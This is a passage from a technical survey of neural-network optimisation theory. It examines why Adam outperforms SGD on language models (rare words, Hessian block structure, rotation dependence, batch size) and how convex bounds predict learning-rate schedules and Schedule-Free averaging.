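One early explanation for Adam's lead was noise in the mini-batch gradient. Very large errors in this gradient are more common in language models than in image classifiers. Adam limits how far each parameter moves in a step, so these errors should hurt Adam less than they hurt SGD. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested this by increasing the batch size. If noise were the cause, Adam's lead should shrink as batches grow and vanish when every step uses the whole dataset.

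They trained models on two image tasks and three language tasks, increasing the batch size about fourfold at a time and tuning the step size separately for each batch size. On the language tasks, Adam's lead over SGD grew with the batch size and was largest with exact gradients. Beyond a certain batch size, larger batches barely changed SGD's progress per step, while Adam needed fewer and fewer steps to reach a given loss.

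SGD behaves this way in the gradient-dominated phase, when curvature limits its progress and reducing noise does not help. The experiment rules out noise as the main cause of the gap between Adam and SGD, but it does not rule out non-convexity, because the training loss was non-convex at every batch size.

### Rare words

According to Zipf's law, the kth most common word in a text occurs about 1/k times as often as the most common one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, the most common word then makes up 9% of the text. Each word outside the thousand most common appears less than once per 11,000 words, but together these words make up 32% of the text.

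In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 and grouped the words it had to predict by frequency, with each group making up about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on every group.

They illustrate the cause with a deliberately simple convex loss, a weighted sum of parabolas. Suppose one class makes up half the data and 500 rare classes make up 0.1% each. Each class has one weight, which starts at 1 and should be 0, and the loss is

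f(w) = ½(0.5w₀² + 0.001w₁² + … + 0.001w₅₀₀²).

The frequent class has a curvature of 0.5, so gradient descent needs a step size below 4. A step size of 2 solves the frequent class in one step but shrinks each rare weight by only 0.2%. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, moves all 501 weights by the same distance. The table shows how much of the starting loss remains, with a step size of 0.1 for sign descent.

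| Steps | Gradient descent, frequent class | Gradient descent, rare classes | Sign descent, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 49.8% | 81% |
| 10 | 0 | 48.0% | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 33.5% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.9% | 0 |

A larger step size does not help gradient descent much. With the best fixed step size, just under 4, it still takes about 490 steps to reach 1% of the starting loss. However, the example favours sign descent, because every weight starts equally far from the minimum and a whole number of steps covers that distance. In general, sign descent with a fixed step size eventually jumps back and forth across the minimum.

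The number of rare classes matters as much as their rarity. The condition number here is 500. A problem with only two classes, with frequencies 500/501 and 1/501, has the same condition number, but one step of gradient descent removes 99.8% of its loss. The loss on the rare class still falls slowly, but it hardly affects the average. A convergence bound based on the condition number is therefore the same for both problems, even though the two-class problem is much easier.

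To check that rare classes cause the gap in networks, Kunstner and colleagues added such classes to image datasets. They gave MNIST about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying digits and adding a barcode in one corner. On the original ten classes, gradient descent and Adam both brought a convolutional network's loss to zero. On the enlarged dataset, gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which contained half of the images, while Adam made progress on both halves. With a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, the two optimisers performed about equally on balanced classes, but Adam led when the class frequencies followed Zipf's law.

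### The same gap in a convex model

Kunstner and colleagues then replaced the network with softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for many classes, which is convex. The label frequencies followed Zipf's law. The inputs were random, so the model could only memorise the labels, which it had enough parameters to do. Gradient descent again made less progress on the rare classes than Adam did, even with exact gradients. They also found a gap between the two optimisers when training only the last layer of a small transformer, which is also a convex problem.

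Softmax regression also shows why dividing by the gradient's size helps. At the start, the model gives every class the same probability, and the curvature is the same for each class's weights. Once the model gives the correct class a probability p, the gradient for class k is roughly proportional to (1 − p)πₖ and the curvature to p(1 − p)πₖ, where πₖ is the class's frequency. Both are now small for rare classes, so dividing by the gradient's size roughly corrects for the low curvature. This relation between gradient and curvature does not hold everywhere, but it emerges during training even though the loss is convex.

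In the simplest case, all examples of a class have the same input, and the inputs of different classes are perpendicular. Kunstner and colleagues proved that, in the limit of very small steps, the loss on class k under gradient descent falls in proportion to 1/(πₖt), where πₖ is the class's frequency and t is the training time. A class that is 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the class's frequency.

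Rare classes alone do not guarantee a gap between Adam and SGD. If the examples' inputs are all nearly perpendicular to one another, gradient descent learns each example independently and fits rare classes as fast as common ones. Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that rare classes are the only reason for Adam's lead.

In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) worked out how the gap between gradient descent and sign descent depends on vocabulary size. Their model predicts the next word from the current word alone, using a linear function and squared loss. The problem is a convex quadratic whose curvatures are the word frequencies. Under Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small relative error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size, while the number sign descent needs grows only with its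 square root. For common vocabulary sizes, they estimate that sign descent needs about a hundredth as many steps. Runs on real web text matched these predictions.

If word frequencies fall faster than Zipf's law predicts, for example like 1/k², gradient descent scales better with vocabulary size than sign descent, instead of worse. It then needs about the same number of steps for any vocabulary size. Both versions of the problem are convex quadratics, so the reversal comes only from the change in word frequencies.

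Standard convex theory would wrongly predict that gradient descent outperforms sign descent under Zipf's law. Known bounds for sign descent grow with the number of parameters, and bounds for gradient descent grow with the condition number. Here the number of parameters grows faster. The bounds mislead because they cover the worst case, not because they assume convexity.

### Blocks with different curvature

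Adam's lead may depend on the architecture as well as on rare words in the data. A transformer contains several kinds of weight matrix, such as the embeddings and the query, key and value matrices of its attention layers. In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat each matrix as a block and compare the eigenvalues of each block's part of the Hessian. These eigenvalues differed greatly from block to block in the transformers they examined, but were similar across blocks in convolutional networks. The eigenvalues of the full Hessian did not reveal this difference between the architectures.

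Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect using two convex quadratics with nine parameters each. Both Hessians have the same nine eigenvalues and a condition number of 5,000, but they differ in how the eigenvalues are grouped into blocks.

| Problem | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different blocks | 1, 2, 3 | 99, 100, 101 | 4,998, 4,999, 5,000 | Adam far ahead |
| Similar blocks | 1, 99, 4,998 | 2, 100, 4,999 | 3, 101, 5,000 | about equal |

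The grouping has no systematic effect on gradient descent, whose speed depends on the eigenvalues and on the starting distance along each direction. It affects Adam because separate step sizes can correct for differences between blocks more easily than for differences within a block. On the problem with different blocks, Zhang and colleagues' bounds suggest that a simplified Adam usually needs about a fifth as many steps as gradient descent.

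They also measured the average difference between blocks in networks before training. It was about 0.1 in the two convolutional networks, 83 in GPT-2 and 286 in a vision transformer, and SGD fell further behind Adam as the difference grew. In a pretrained GPT-2, the difference was only 19, and SGD reached a loss similar to Adam's during fine-tuning, although more slowly.

This account is compatible with the one based on rare words, since the weights for a common word and a rare word also have very different curvatures. But for vision transformers on ordinary ImageNet, Kunstner and colleagues found little difference between SGD and Adam, while Zhang and colleagues found Adam well ahead. Zhang and colleagues say that differences between blocks are an important cause, but not the only one. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) repeats this account but leaves open whether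 the Hessians of convolutional networks have the same near-block-diagonal structure.

### The choice of coordinates

Adam's speed also depends on the coordinates. On the quadratic ½(100x² + y²), starting from a point where x and y are equal, the gradient for x is 100 times the gradient for y. Sign descent corrects for this by moving both equally far. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives the new parameters u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. At the starting point u = 1, v = 0, their gradients are 50.5 and 49.5. Sign descent now lowers u and v by the same amount, which changes x, the steep direction, but leaves y, the flat direction, no closer to the minimum.

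Rotating the coordinates does not change convexity, the condition number or the smoothness constant L, and it only rotates the path of SGD. These properties therefore cannot explain when Adam is fast. An explanation has to include how the loss lines up with the coordinates, which matters for both convex and non-convex losses.

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, tested this on networks. They rotated each gradient at random, let Adam compute its update, and rotated the update back. Rotating the entire parameter space slowed training by 16% for GPT-2 and 96% for a vision transformer, but had little effect on a ResNet-50, where Adam has no clear advantage over SGD. Rotating only the weights that feed into the same unit did no harm. Adam performed better with rotations based on the singular vectors of each layer's gradient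 matrix than in the ordinary coordinates.

A few theories do depend on the coordinates. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) cites analyses that measure smoothness coordinate by coordinate and derive better rates for adaptive methods than for SGD. Maes and colleagues examined three coordinate-dependent assumptions on GPT-2 and found that none fully explained the effects of rotation, though coordinate-wise smoothness came closest. The choice of coordinates can also change the solution. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that, in a small matrix-recovery problem, a rotation changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size, while gradient descent's solution stayed the same.

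### How much of Adam is sign descent

In the 2023 experiments with exact gradients, Kunstner and colleagues found that sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam. With small batches, sign descent could be worse than plain SGD. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped less, so most of the benefit comes from changing the direction of the step.

In *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models*, Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2024) compared optimisers on language models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Adam, Adafactor, Lion and Signum performed about equally well, and only SGD did worse. Adafactor is a version of Adam that uses less memory. Signum averages the gradients as momentum does, then steps by the sign of each entry of the average.

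They also looked for the parts of the network that need Adam's scaling. Training most weight matrices with SGD barely hurt performance, as long as the output layer and the normalisation layers had adaptive step sizes. In the output layer, the weights for each word needed their own step size, which fits the explanation based on rare words. Word frequencies explain less directly why the normalisation layers need adaptive step sizes.

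Signum is still not quite as good as Adam. For *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, Orvieto and Gower (2025) trained more than 1,300 language models, most with 160 million parameters. The table gives the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on held-out text after tuning.

| Optimiser | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Adam | 21.86 |
| Signum | 23.23 |
| RMSProp (Adam without momentum) | 27.04 |
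| SGD with momentum, clipping single entries of the momentum | 33.40 |
| Sign descent without momentum | 36.78 |
| SGD with momentum, clipping the whole gradient | 37.76 |
| SGD with momentum, no clipping | 53.62 |

Signum closes 96% of the perplexity gap between SGD and Adam, but Adam reaches Signum's final result with three quarters of the training tokens, which would save a great deal of money on a large model. The 96% is measured against SGD without gradient clipping. Against SGD with clipping, which is standard for language models, Signum closes 91% of the gap. Without momentum, sign descent barely beats clipped SGD, so taking signs does not by itself explain Adam's performance.

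Orvieto and Gower may disagree with Zhao and colleagues partly because they trained on longer sequences, mostly 2,048 tokens rather than 512. When they used 512, Signum came closer to Adam, though its perplexity was still 0.7 points higher. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that sign-based methods match or sometimes beat Adam on models of moderate size when batches are large enough. So sign descent explains much of why Adam beats SGD, but it is too crude to predict small differences between good optimisers.

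### SGD with small batches

SGD can train language models well if the batches are small enough. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens. With 64 sequences per batch, tuned SGD with momentum performed about as well as Adam, but with 1,024 it performed far worse. In longer runs with batches of 8 and 16, SGD beat Adam on models of 410 million and one billion parameters.

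In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a 30-million-parameter model with batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. At the smallest batch sizes, SGD without momentum, Adam, Adafactor and Muon all reached a similar loss, and the differences grew with the batch size. They adjusted β₂ so that Adam averaged squared gradients over the same number of tokens at every batch size. For GPT-2, this meant raising β₂ from 0.95 at a batch size of 512 to 0.9999 at a batch size of one. Srećković and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.95, so some of SGD's lead in their longest runs may come from poor settings for Adam.

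These results do not fit a simple version of the rare-word explanation, because the same words are just as rare in small batches. When Srećković and colleagues grouped words by frequency, SGD with large batches did worse than Adam on every group, especially rare words. SGD did not have this problem with rare words when batches were small.

The number of steps explains much of the difference. With a fixed number of tokens, a batch of 64 gives 16 times as many steps as a batch of 1,024. In the example with 500 rare classes, SGD that draws one training example at a time and uses a step size of 1 sets a class's weight to zero the first time that class appears. After about 4,000 examples, the average remaining loss is 0.9% of the starting loss. Exact gradient descent with a step size of 2 takes 1,000 steps to reach that level, and each step uses the entire dataset. Real text is harder because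 different words share features and the same word can have several plausible successors, but taking many steps on small batches helps there too.

Larger batches help sign descent more than they help SGD. Suppose the true gradient of a parameter is a tenth of the typical noise in a single example's gradient. With one example, the estimated gradient has the right sign 54% of the time, so the parameter moves in the right direction by 8% of the step size on average. With 100 examples, the sign is right 84% of the time and the average movement is 68% of the step size. SGD's average movement at a given step size is the same for both batches. A larger batch can allow SGD to take larger steps, but only until curvature limits the step size.

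Srećković and colleagues also tested the convex quadratics from the block experiments with added noise. Larger batches helped Adam whether the blocks were similar or different, but hardly helped SGD. The gap between the two optimisers was largest when the blocks were different. A convex problem can therefore also reproduce the effect of batch size.

### Gaps outside language data

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tested the rival explanations on text, images, DNA and molecules. They tuned the learning rate and momentum for both optimisers and compared the final training losses.

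Adam can lead SGD even when no classes are rare. On human DNA, with a vocabulary of five almost equally common symbols, SGD's loss was about 11% higher than Adam's. On predicting a numerical property of molecules, a task with no classes, SGD's loss was about 20% higher. Adam's lead does not require attention either, because it remained on text when convolutions replaced the attention layers.

SGD can also outperform Adam where the usual explanations predict the reverse. On ImageNet-21K, which has 19,167 classes with Zipf-like frequencies, a vision transformer reached a loss about 12% lower with SGD than with Adam. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment on a version of ImageNet with many rare classes. Adam's lead fell from 0.183 in the original set-up to 0.012 after they modernised the transformer and clipped the gradients. Rare classes evidently slow SGD in some networks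 but not in others.

Small changes to a network's architecture can reverse which optimiser reaches the lower loss on the same data. On ImageNet-21K with a batch size of 1,024, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached a 13% lower loss with SGD than with Adam. After Zhang and colleagues changed its normalisation, activation function and type of convolution, SGD's loss was 12% higher than Adam's.

In a language model with 50 million parameters, using Adam only for the output layer and SGD elsewhere closed 69% of the gap between SGD and Adam. Using Adam for the embeddings and normalisation layers as well raised this to 88%. Training the output layer is a convex problem when the other layers are held fixed. Much of Adam's lead therefore comes from a part of the network that is convex on its own. But the features that reach this layer change during training, so non-convexity may still contribute indirectly.

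In most of the set-ups, SGD led with small batches and Adam with large ones, but the crossover point varied widely. Adam led at every batch size on DNA, while SGD still led for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K at a batch size of 65,536.

Zhang and colleagues explain this variation by comparing upper bounds for sign descent and SGD with normalised gradients, both with momentum. The comparison depends on two smoothness constants, the usual L and a second, L∞, which measures how fast the gradient can change when every parameter moves equally far, as in sign descent. If L∞/L is greater than the cube root of the number of parameters, normalised SGD has the better bound at every batch size. If it is smaller, sign descent has the better bound once batches are large enough.

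On a quadratic without interactions between parameters, L is the largest curvature and L∞ is the sum of all curvatures. In the example with one frequent and 500 rare classes, L∞/L is 2, which is below the cube root of 501 (about 8), so the bounds favour sign descent with large batches. If all 501 classes were equally common, the ratio would be 501 and the bounds would favour SGD. Upper bounds can rank optimisers wrongly, but these bounds do not assume convexity, and they show how two convex problems can favour different optimisers.

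### A convex problem or an unrepresentative one

Convexity does not separate the problems on which Adam leads from the others.

| | Gradient descent or SGD keeps up | Adam or sign descent is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | quadratic with similar blocks; bigram model with frequencies like 1/k² | softmax regression with many rare classes; quadratic with different blocks |
| Not convex | convolutional network on MNIST; ResNet-18 on balanced ImageNet classes | the same networks with many rare classes; GPT-2 with large batches |

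Logistic regression on MNIST is a poor model of language-model training partly because MNIST has only ten classes of similar size. A convolutional network trained on MNIST has the same flaw, even though it is non-convex. A convex problem with thousands of classes and realistic class frequencies can show a weakness of gradient descent that does not appear in either test. It also needs so little compute that it can be run with many batch sizes and step sizes.

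Such a test would be realistic in only one respect. It would not have predicted Adam's lead on DNA or SGD's lead on ImageNet-21K, where the architecture and other properties of the data matter. Some of Adam's lead on networks may also depend on effects that cannot occur on a quadratic, such as the speedup RMSProp gets from moving into flatter regions.

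## Where convex theory does predict network training

Learning-rate schedules are the clearest counterexample to the strong sceptical claim that nothing useful carries over from convex losses to networks. A convergence bound for SGD on convex losses has the same shape as the loss curves of transformers trained with AdamW, and researchers have used the bound to choose learning rates that lowered the final loss.

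### The loss drop during cooldown

After a short warmup, linear decay lowers the learning rate from its peak to zero in a straight line, while the cosine schedule, long the default for language models, lowers it along half a cosine wave. The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) holds the rate constant for most of the run and then lowers it to zero in a short cooldown. The loss falls slowly while the rate is constant and drops suddenly once the cooldown begins. Practitioners arrived at these schedules mostly by trial and error.

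In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025), Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues found the same drop in a bound that Aaron Defazio and others published in 2023. The bound assumes a convex loss and stochastic gradients whose average squared length is at most G². It needs no smoothness constant, so the loss may have kinks, as |x| does at zero.

The proof follows the distance to a minimiser w*. One SGD step with step size αₜ changes the square of that distance as follows:

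‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² = ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2αₜ gₜ·(wₜ − w*) + αₜ²‖gₜ‖².

On a convex loss, the product gₜ·(wₜ − w*) is on average at least f(wₜ) − f*. Let D be the starting distance, S the sum of all the step sizes and Q the sum of their squares. Adding up the steps gives

average of f(wₜ) − f* ≤ D²/(2S) + G²Q/(2S),

where steps with a larger step size count for more in the average. This limits the average loss over the run, but people normally use the parameters from the last step. The bound for those has an extra term,

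(G²/2) Σₖ (αₖ/Sₖ₊₁)(Qₖ/Sₖ),

where k runs over all steps but the last, and Sₖ and Qₖ are the same sums taken only from step k to the end.

With a constant step size and T steps, αₖ/Sₖ₊₁ is 1/(T − k). These fractions are largest near the end of the run and add up to about ln T. The other factor, Qₖ/Sₖ, is an average of the remaining step sizes. A cooldown shrinks this average towards zero where αₖ/Sₖ₊₁ becomes large, which removes the logarithm.

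The table shows the bound for 10,000 steps with D = G = 1, no warmup, and the best peak step size for each schedule.

| Schedule | Best peak step size | Bound after the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0030 | 0.0328 |
| WSD, cooldown over the last 20% | 0.0051 | 0.0216 |
| Cosine, down to zero | 0.0097 | 0.0206 |
| Linear decay | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |

In the WSD run, the bound is 0.039 when the cooldown starts at step 8,000. Another 2,000 steps at the constant rate would lower it only to 0.037, but the cooldown lowers it to 0.022.

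Schaipp and colleagues plotted a convex bound on the loss at the last step next to the validation loss of a Llama-type model with 210 million parameters, and the curves have very similar shapes. A more standard bound, on the lowest loss reached so far, does not resemble the measured curves. The last-step bound also implies that the best peak learning rate falls like 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps, and that it is about twice as high for a cosine schedule as for a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule. Earlier experiments on language models had found both patterns.

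An upper bound could have the right shape by accident, so Schaipp and colleagues also ran a computer search for worst-case convex losses over 60 steps. This search gives a lower bound, which had the same drop. The actual loss also dropped this way when they ran gradient descent on a two-parameter convex problem with kinks. The drop was clearly visible in the upper bound only if the gradients did not shrink towards zero during training. In a language model, mini-batch noise keeps the gradients from shrinking towards zero.

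If the gradients keep the same average size, the learning-rate schedule that minimises the convex bound is linear decay. No schedule has a better guarantee for the worst convex loss the bound covers. Defazio and others compared many schedules on several machine-learning tasks in 2023, and linear decay did best on average. So a schedule derived from worst-case convex analysis also works well on networks.

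### Predictions tested on language models

Matching known curves is weaker evidence than predicting new ones, so Schaipp and colleagues used the bound to set learning rates for models with 124 and 210 million parameters. In one test, they had tuned WSD for 50,000 steps and wanted to extend the run to 100,000 or 200,000 steps without repeating the constant stretch. The old rate would be too high for the extended run, so they used the bound to calculate a lower one. From step 40,000, they multiplied the rate by 0.525 for the shorter extension and 0.375 for the longer one. This lowered the final validation loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the old rate. Achieving the same improvement by training longer would have taken about 6% more steps for the shorter extension and 7% more for the longer one.

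The other test transferred a learning rate between schedules. According to the bound, someone who has tuned WSD with a 20% cooldown should double the peak rate when switching to linear decay. In a sweep on the 124-million-parameter model, the best peak rate for linear decay was almost exactly double the best rate for the 20% cooldown. The final loss was 2.9535 with linear decay and 2.9660 with the best 20% cooldown.

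These gains are modest, and Schaipp and colleagues acknowledge the theory's limits. The theory concerns SGD, while most of their experiments use AdamW, although they also ran SGD on ImageNet. It assumes convexity, and they have no explanation for why it still works when the problem is not convex. The comparison with test loss makes sense only when training and test loss are close, as they usually are for language models. The bound also cannot explain why one optimiser does better than another.

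### The same bound with fitted constants

Nobody knows D, G or the minimum loss for a real network, so Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, fitted all three to the losses measured on half of the training steps. They then predicted the loss on the other half, for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The formula explained at least 95% of the variance with SGD and AdamW on the ResNet, and with AdamW and a variant of Muon on GPT-2.

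Many formulas can fit a smooth, falling curve, so the high percentage is weak evidence by itself. Runs in which the learning rate repeatedly rose and fell are better evidence, because the loss rose and fell with it and the formula matched these swings.

For the loss at the end of a run, the formula reduces to

final loss ≈ L∞ + q/√T,

provided that the schedule decays suitably and the peak learning rate is proportional to 1/√T. The constants L∞ and q depend on the model and the optimiser. Bu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models in 240 runs of 100 to 500,000 steps. The formula worked from about 2,500 steps onwards, and it extrapolated to runs about 80 times longer and models 70 times larger. It also fitted the published results of DeepMind's Chinchilla runs, for 15 model sizes from 74 million to 12.6 billion parameters.

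The 1/√T rule for the learning rate is less settled than these fits suggest. Bu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the best peak rate scaled as T^−0.125, or with exponents between −0.32 and −0.70. *Universal scaling law* (2026) nevertheless uses the rule, which helps rescaled loss curves from models of different sizes fall onto a single curve.

Once D is fitted, it no longer represents the distance to a minimum, and a good fit does not show that the loss is convex. Bu and colleagues add that the method fails to predict test loss when a model overfits badly, and that they do not know why training behaves as if the loss were convex.

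### Schedule-Free averaging

Linear decay and cosine require choosing the length of the run in advance, and WSD requires a cooldown before the model is ready to use. In convex theory, another way to reduce noise is to average the parameters over the run. On a convex loss, the simpler bound above also applies to the averaged parameters, because their loss is never higher than the average loss over the run.

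Polyak and Ruppert developed such averaging around 1990, but *Taking the Road Less Scheduled with Adaptive Polyak Steps* (2025) notes that it does far worse in practice than its theory suggests. Defazio and others made it practical in 2024 with Schedule-Free learning, which computes each gradient close to the running average. It uses three sequences of parameters. The base sequence z takes the steps, x is the average of z so far, and y is the point at which the optimiser computes the gradient. Step t goes as follows:

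1. Set y = (1 − β)z + βx, usually with β = 0.9.
2. Compute the gradient g at y and update z ← z − αg.
3. Update the average, x ← (t·x + z)/(t + 1).

The model to use at any time is x. With β = 0 the method is ordinary Polyak–Ruppert averaging, and with β = 1 it computes every gradient at the average. SGD, AdamW or Muon can supply the step for z.

The loss |w| illustrates the effect of the mixing. Starting from w = 1 with step size 0.4, plain SGD moves to 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2, then alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever.

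| Steps taken | Schedule-Free z | Schedule-Free x | Average of plain SGD's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.16 |

The early points slow the plain average's approach to the minimum. In Schedule-Free, y stays positive while the average x is clearly positive, so z keeps moving left, far past the minimum, and lowers the average. From step 9 onwards, x stays within 0.02 of the minimum, even though the step size is never reduced.

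When SGD runs on a convex loss with the best constant step size, the error of x after T steps is at most DG/√T, with no logarithmic factor.

On a non-convex loss, the average of good points can be bad, as is the midpoint between two minima of the two-weight network. *Understanding Schedule-Free Methods in Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) notes that guarantees for averages are generally weak in this setting. It argues that averaging is safer once training is near a minimum where the loss behaves like a convex function.

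### Schedule-Free on large language models

The original Schedule-Free method did well on small models but fell behind learning-rate schedules at large batch sizes. In *ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026), a revised version took 31% less training time than AdamW with linear decay to reach the same loss, on a model with 120 million parameters and 1,000 training tokens per parameter. AdamW's learning rate was tuned, while the revised version set its own automatically. At the same number of tokens per parameter, the revised version also had a lower final loss than AdamW on models of up to one billion parameters.

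The advantage depends on long training. Defazio concludes that, overall, ScheduleFree+ has no advantage in final loss at 20 to 100 tokens per parameter, though the individual results are more mixed. At 100 tokens per parameter, it beat linear decay on all models except the largest, which had two billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it was ahead on the smaller models and slightly behind on the larger ones.

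The loss of x closely follows the convex rate within a single run. Defazio fitted the curve

loss = a/√(t + b) + c

to a model with 500 million parameters, using only the part between 5% and 15% of the run. The fitted curve predicted the rest of the 500-billion-token run almost exactly. An ordinary training run does not normally show this rate, because its latest parameters have not been averaged and its learning rate changes.

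Several of the changes came from outside convex theory:

- Defazio put momentum back into the base optimiser, after small experiments had led to its removal in 2024. Without it, training deteriorated sharply at two million tokens per batch. The usual worst-case bounds show no benefit from momentum with noisy gradients.
- In layers followed by normalisation, shrinking the weights leaves the output unchanged but makes the gradients larger. The average of points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, so averaging shrinks the weights and raises the effective learning rate. Defazio compensates by dividing the step size by the size of the gradient and changing how weight decay depends on the step size.
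- Averaging starts only after an initial period, because the size of the weights changes quickly at first.
- In long runs, β rises from 0.8 to 0.965. Experiments had shown that low values work better early and high values later. The increase is spread over the planned length of the run, so it brings back some dependence on that length, but the method also beat schedules in long runs without it.

Convex theory contributed to other parts of the method. Under the theory, steps should be smaller when gradients are larger. The theory also supports giving later points more weight in the average, which helped in long runs. The automatic learning rate is a version of Polyak's rule. Because this convex method needed substantial changes for networks, the 31% does not measure the contribution of convex theory alone.

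### Which convex inequalities hold during training

The assumptions behind these bounds can be checked on real training runs. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) measured whether the inequalities used in the proofs hold along an optimiser's path. A proof can work even if they hold only there.

The bound for schedules relies on ∇f(wₜ)·(wₜ − w*) being at least f(wₜ) − f(w*). Tran and colleagues summed each side over the run and divided the first sum by the second, using the final parameters of an earlier run as w*. On a convex loss this ratio is at least 1. A ratio of 0.5 would only double the bound on the average loss, but a negative ratio would make the argument fail.

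| Task | Ratio with AdamW | Ratio with SGD and momentum |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | consistent with convexity | above 0.5 |
| BERT on web text | between 0.1 and 1 | between 0.1 and 1 |
| GPT-2 on the Pile, a text dataset | negative | negative |

The ImageNet experiment showed a similar failure to the GPT-2 one. Over the short distance between consecutive steps, however, the loss behaved on average like a convex function in most experiments, including GPT-2 but not ImageNet.

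The GPT-2 result is hard to reconcile with the convex explanation of learning-rate schedules, because the bound matches loss curves from similar models. The mismatch may come from the choice of w*, since the proof needs only one suitable reference point and the end of an earlier run may not be one. Alternatively, the shape of the bound may follow from some weaker property that networks share with convex losses. The measurements do not settle this, so the evidence supports the bound more strongly as a prediction than as an explanation.

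The smoothness assumption held up less well. Tran and colleagues measured how much the mini-batch gradient changed per unit of distance between steps, and in many runs with tuned schedules this ratio reached 1,000 to 1,000,000. A smoothness constant L of 1,000,000 would limit the step size of gradient descent to 0.000002. The ratio also rose when the learning rate fell, as expected at the edge of stability.

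They also tested the usual account of progress on smooth losses, in which each small step goes downhill and the slope in that direction is still negative when the step ends. On almost every network, the slope at the end of the step was positive on average. GPT-2 on the Pile was an exception, but its average slope also became positive after they shuffled the data.

This finding alone is not evidence against convexity. On the parabola ½hx², a step size of 1.5/h moves x to −0.5x. The loss falls to a quarter of its initial value, but the step has passed the minimum, so the slope along the step is positive at the end. The measurements are therefore consistent with an optimiser that bounces between the walls of a valley, and rule out explanations that need very small steps.

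Tran and colleagues tested an alternative that needs neither convexity nor smoothness. If the optimiser multiplies each update by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected change in loss equals the expected inner product of the new gradient and the unscaled update. On GPT-2, the sum of these inner products closely followed the measured change in loss.

### The noisy quadratic model

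Some of the most successful convex predictions about batch size come from a quadratic loss with noisy gradients. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) used one with 10,000 directions, whose curvatures were 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. They set the variance of the gradient noise in each direction equal to the curvature. They based the curvatures and the noise on measurements and theory for real networks, and the predictions depend on both choices.

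With SGD, each direction can be solved separately. If its curvature is h, its single-example noise variance is c and the batch size is B, the expected loss after t steps is

(1 − αh)²ᵗ × (starting loss) + (1 − (1 − αh)²ᵗ) × αc/(2B(2 − αh)).

The first term is the remaining starting error, and the second rises towards a limit set by the noise. A larger step size shrinks the first term faster but raises this limit, while a larger batch lowers it.

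When the step size α is small, adding momentum β has almost the same effect as raising the step size to α/(1 − β). It speeds up convergence but also raises the noise floor, so with small batches, plain SGD with a larger step size would do as well. With large batches, the noise floor is low and stability, rather than noise, limits the step size, so momentum can help. Preconditioning, which rescales the gradient to correct for curvature, has the same trade-off as Newton's method.

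Zhang and colleagues checked these predictions on four image-classifier architectures and one small transformer. They tuned every optimiser separately at each batch size and counted the steps it took to reach a target result.

| Prediction of the quadratic | Result on networks |
|---|---|
| Momentum helps only with large batches | Confirmed |
| Preconditioning keeps larger batches useful for longer than momentum does | Confirmed for Adam and more strongly for K-FAC |
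| Preconditioning also saves some steps with small batches | True in some cases |
| Averaging the parameters helps mainly with small batches | Confirmed on the two networks tested |
| The best learning rate grows in proportion to batch size, then levels off | Confirmed for plain SGD on the two networks tested |

The quadratic also gave a sensible learning-rate schedule. With small batches, the best schedule kept the rate high for most of the run and then lowered it roughly exponentially. Scheduling was no better than a constant rate with large batches. Simulating the quadratic takes seconds, whereas comparable experiments on networks can take weeks.

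Unlike many convex benchmarks, the quadratic had realistic noise and a realistic spread of curvatures, and Zhang and colleagues varied the batch size.

### Quadratic copies of a language model

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, tested how long a convex approximation can stand in for a language model. They trained a 150-million-parameter transformer on three billion tokens and saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training. From each checkpoint, they continued training on a convex approximation of the loss and evaluated the resulting parameters on the real model.

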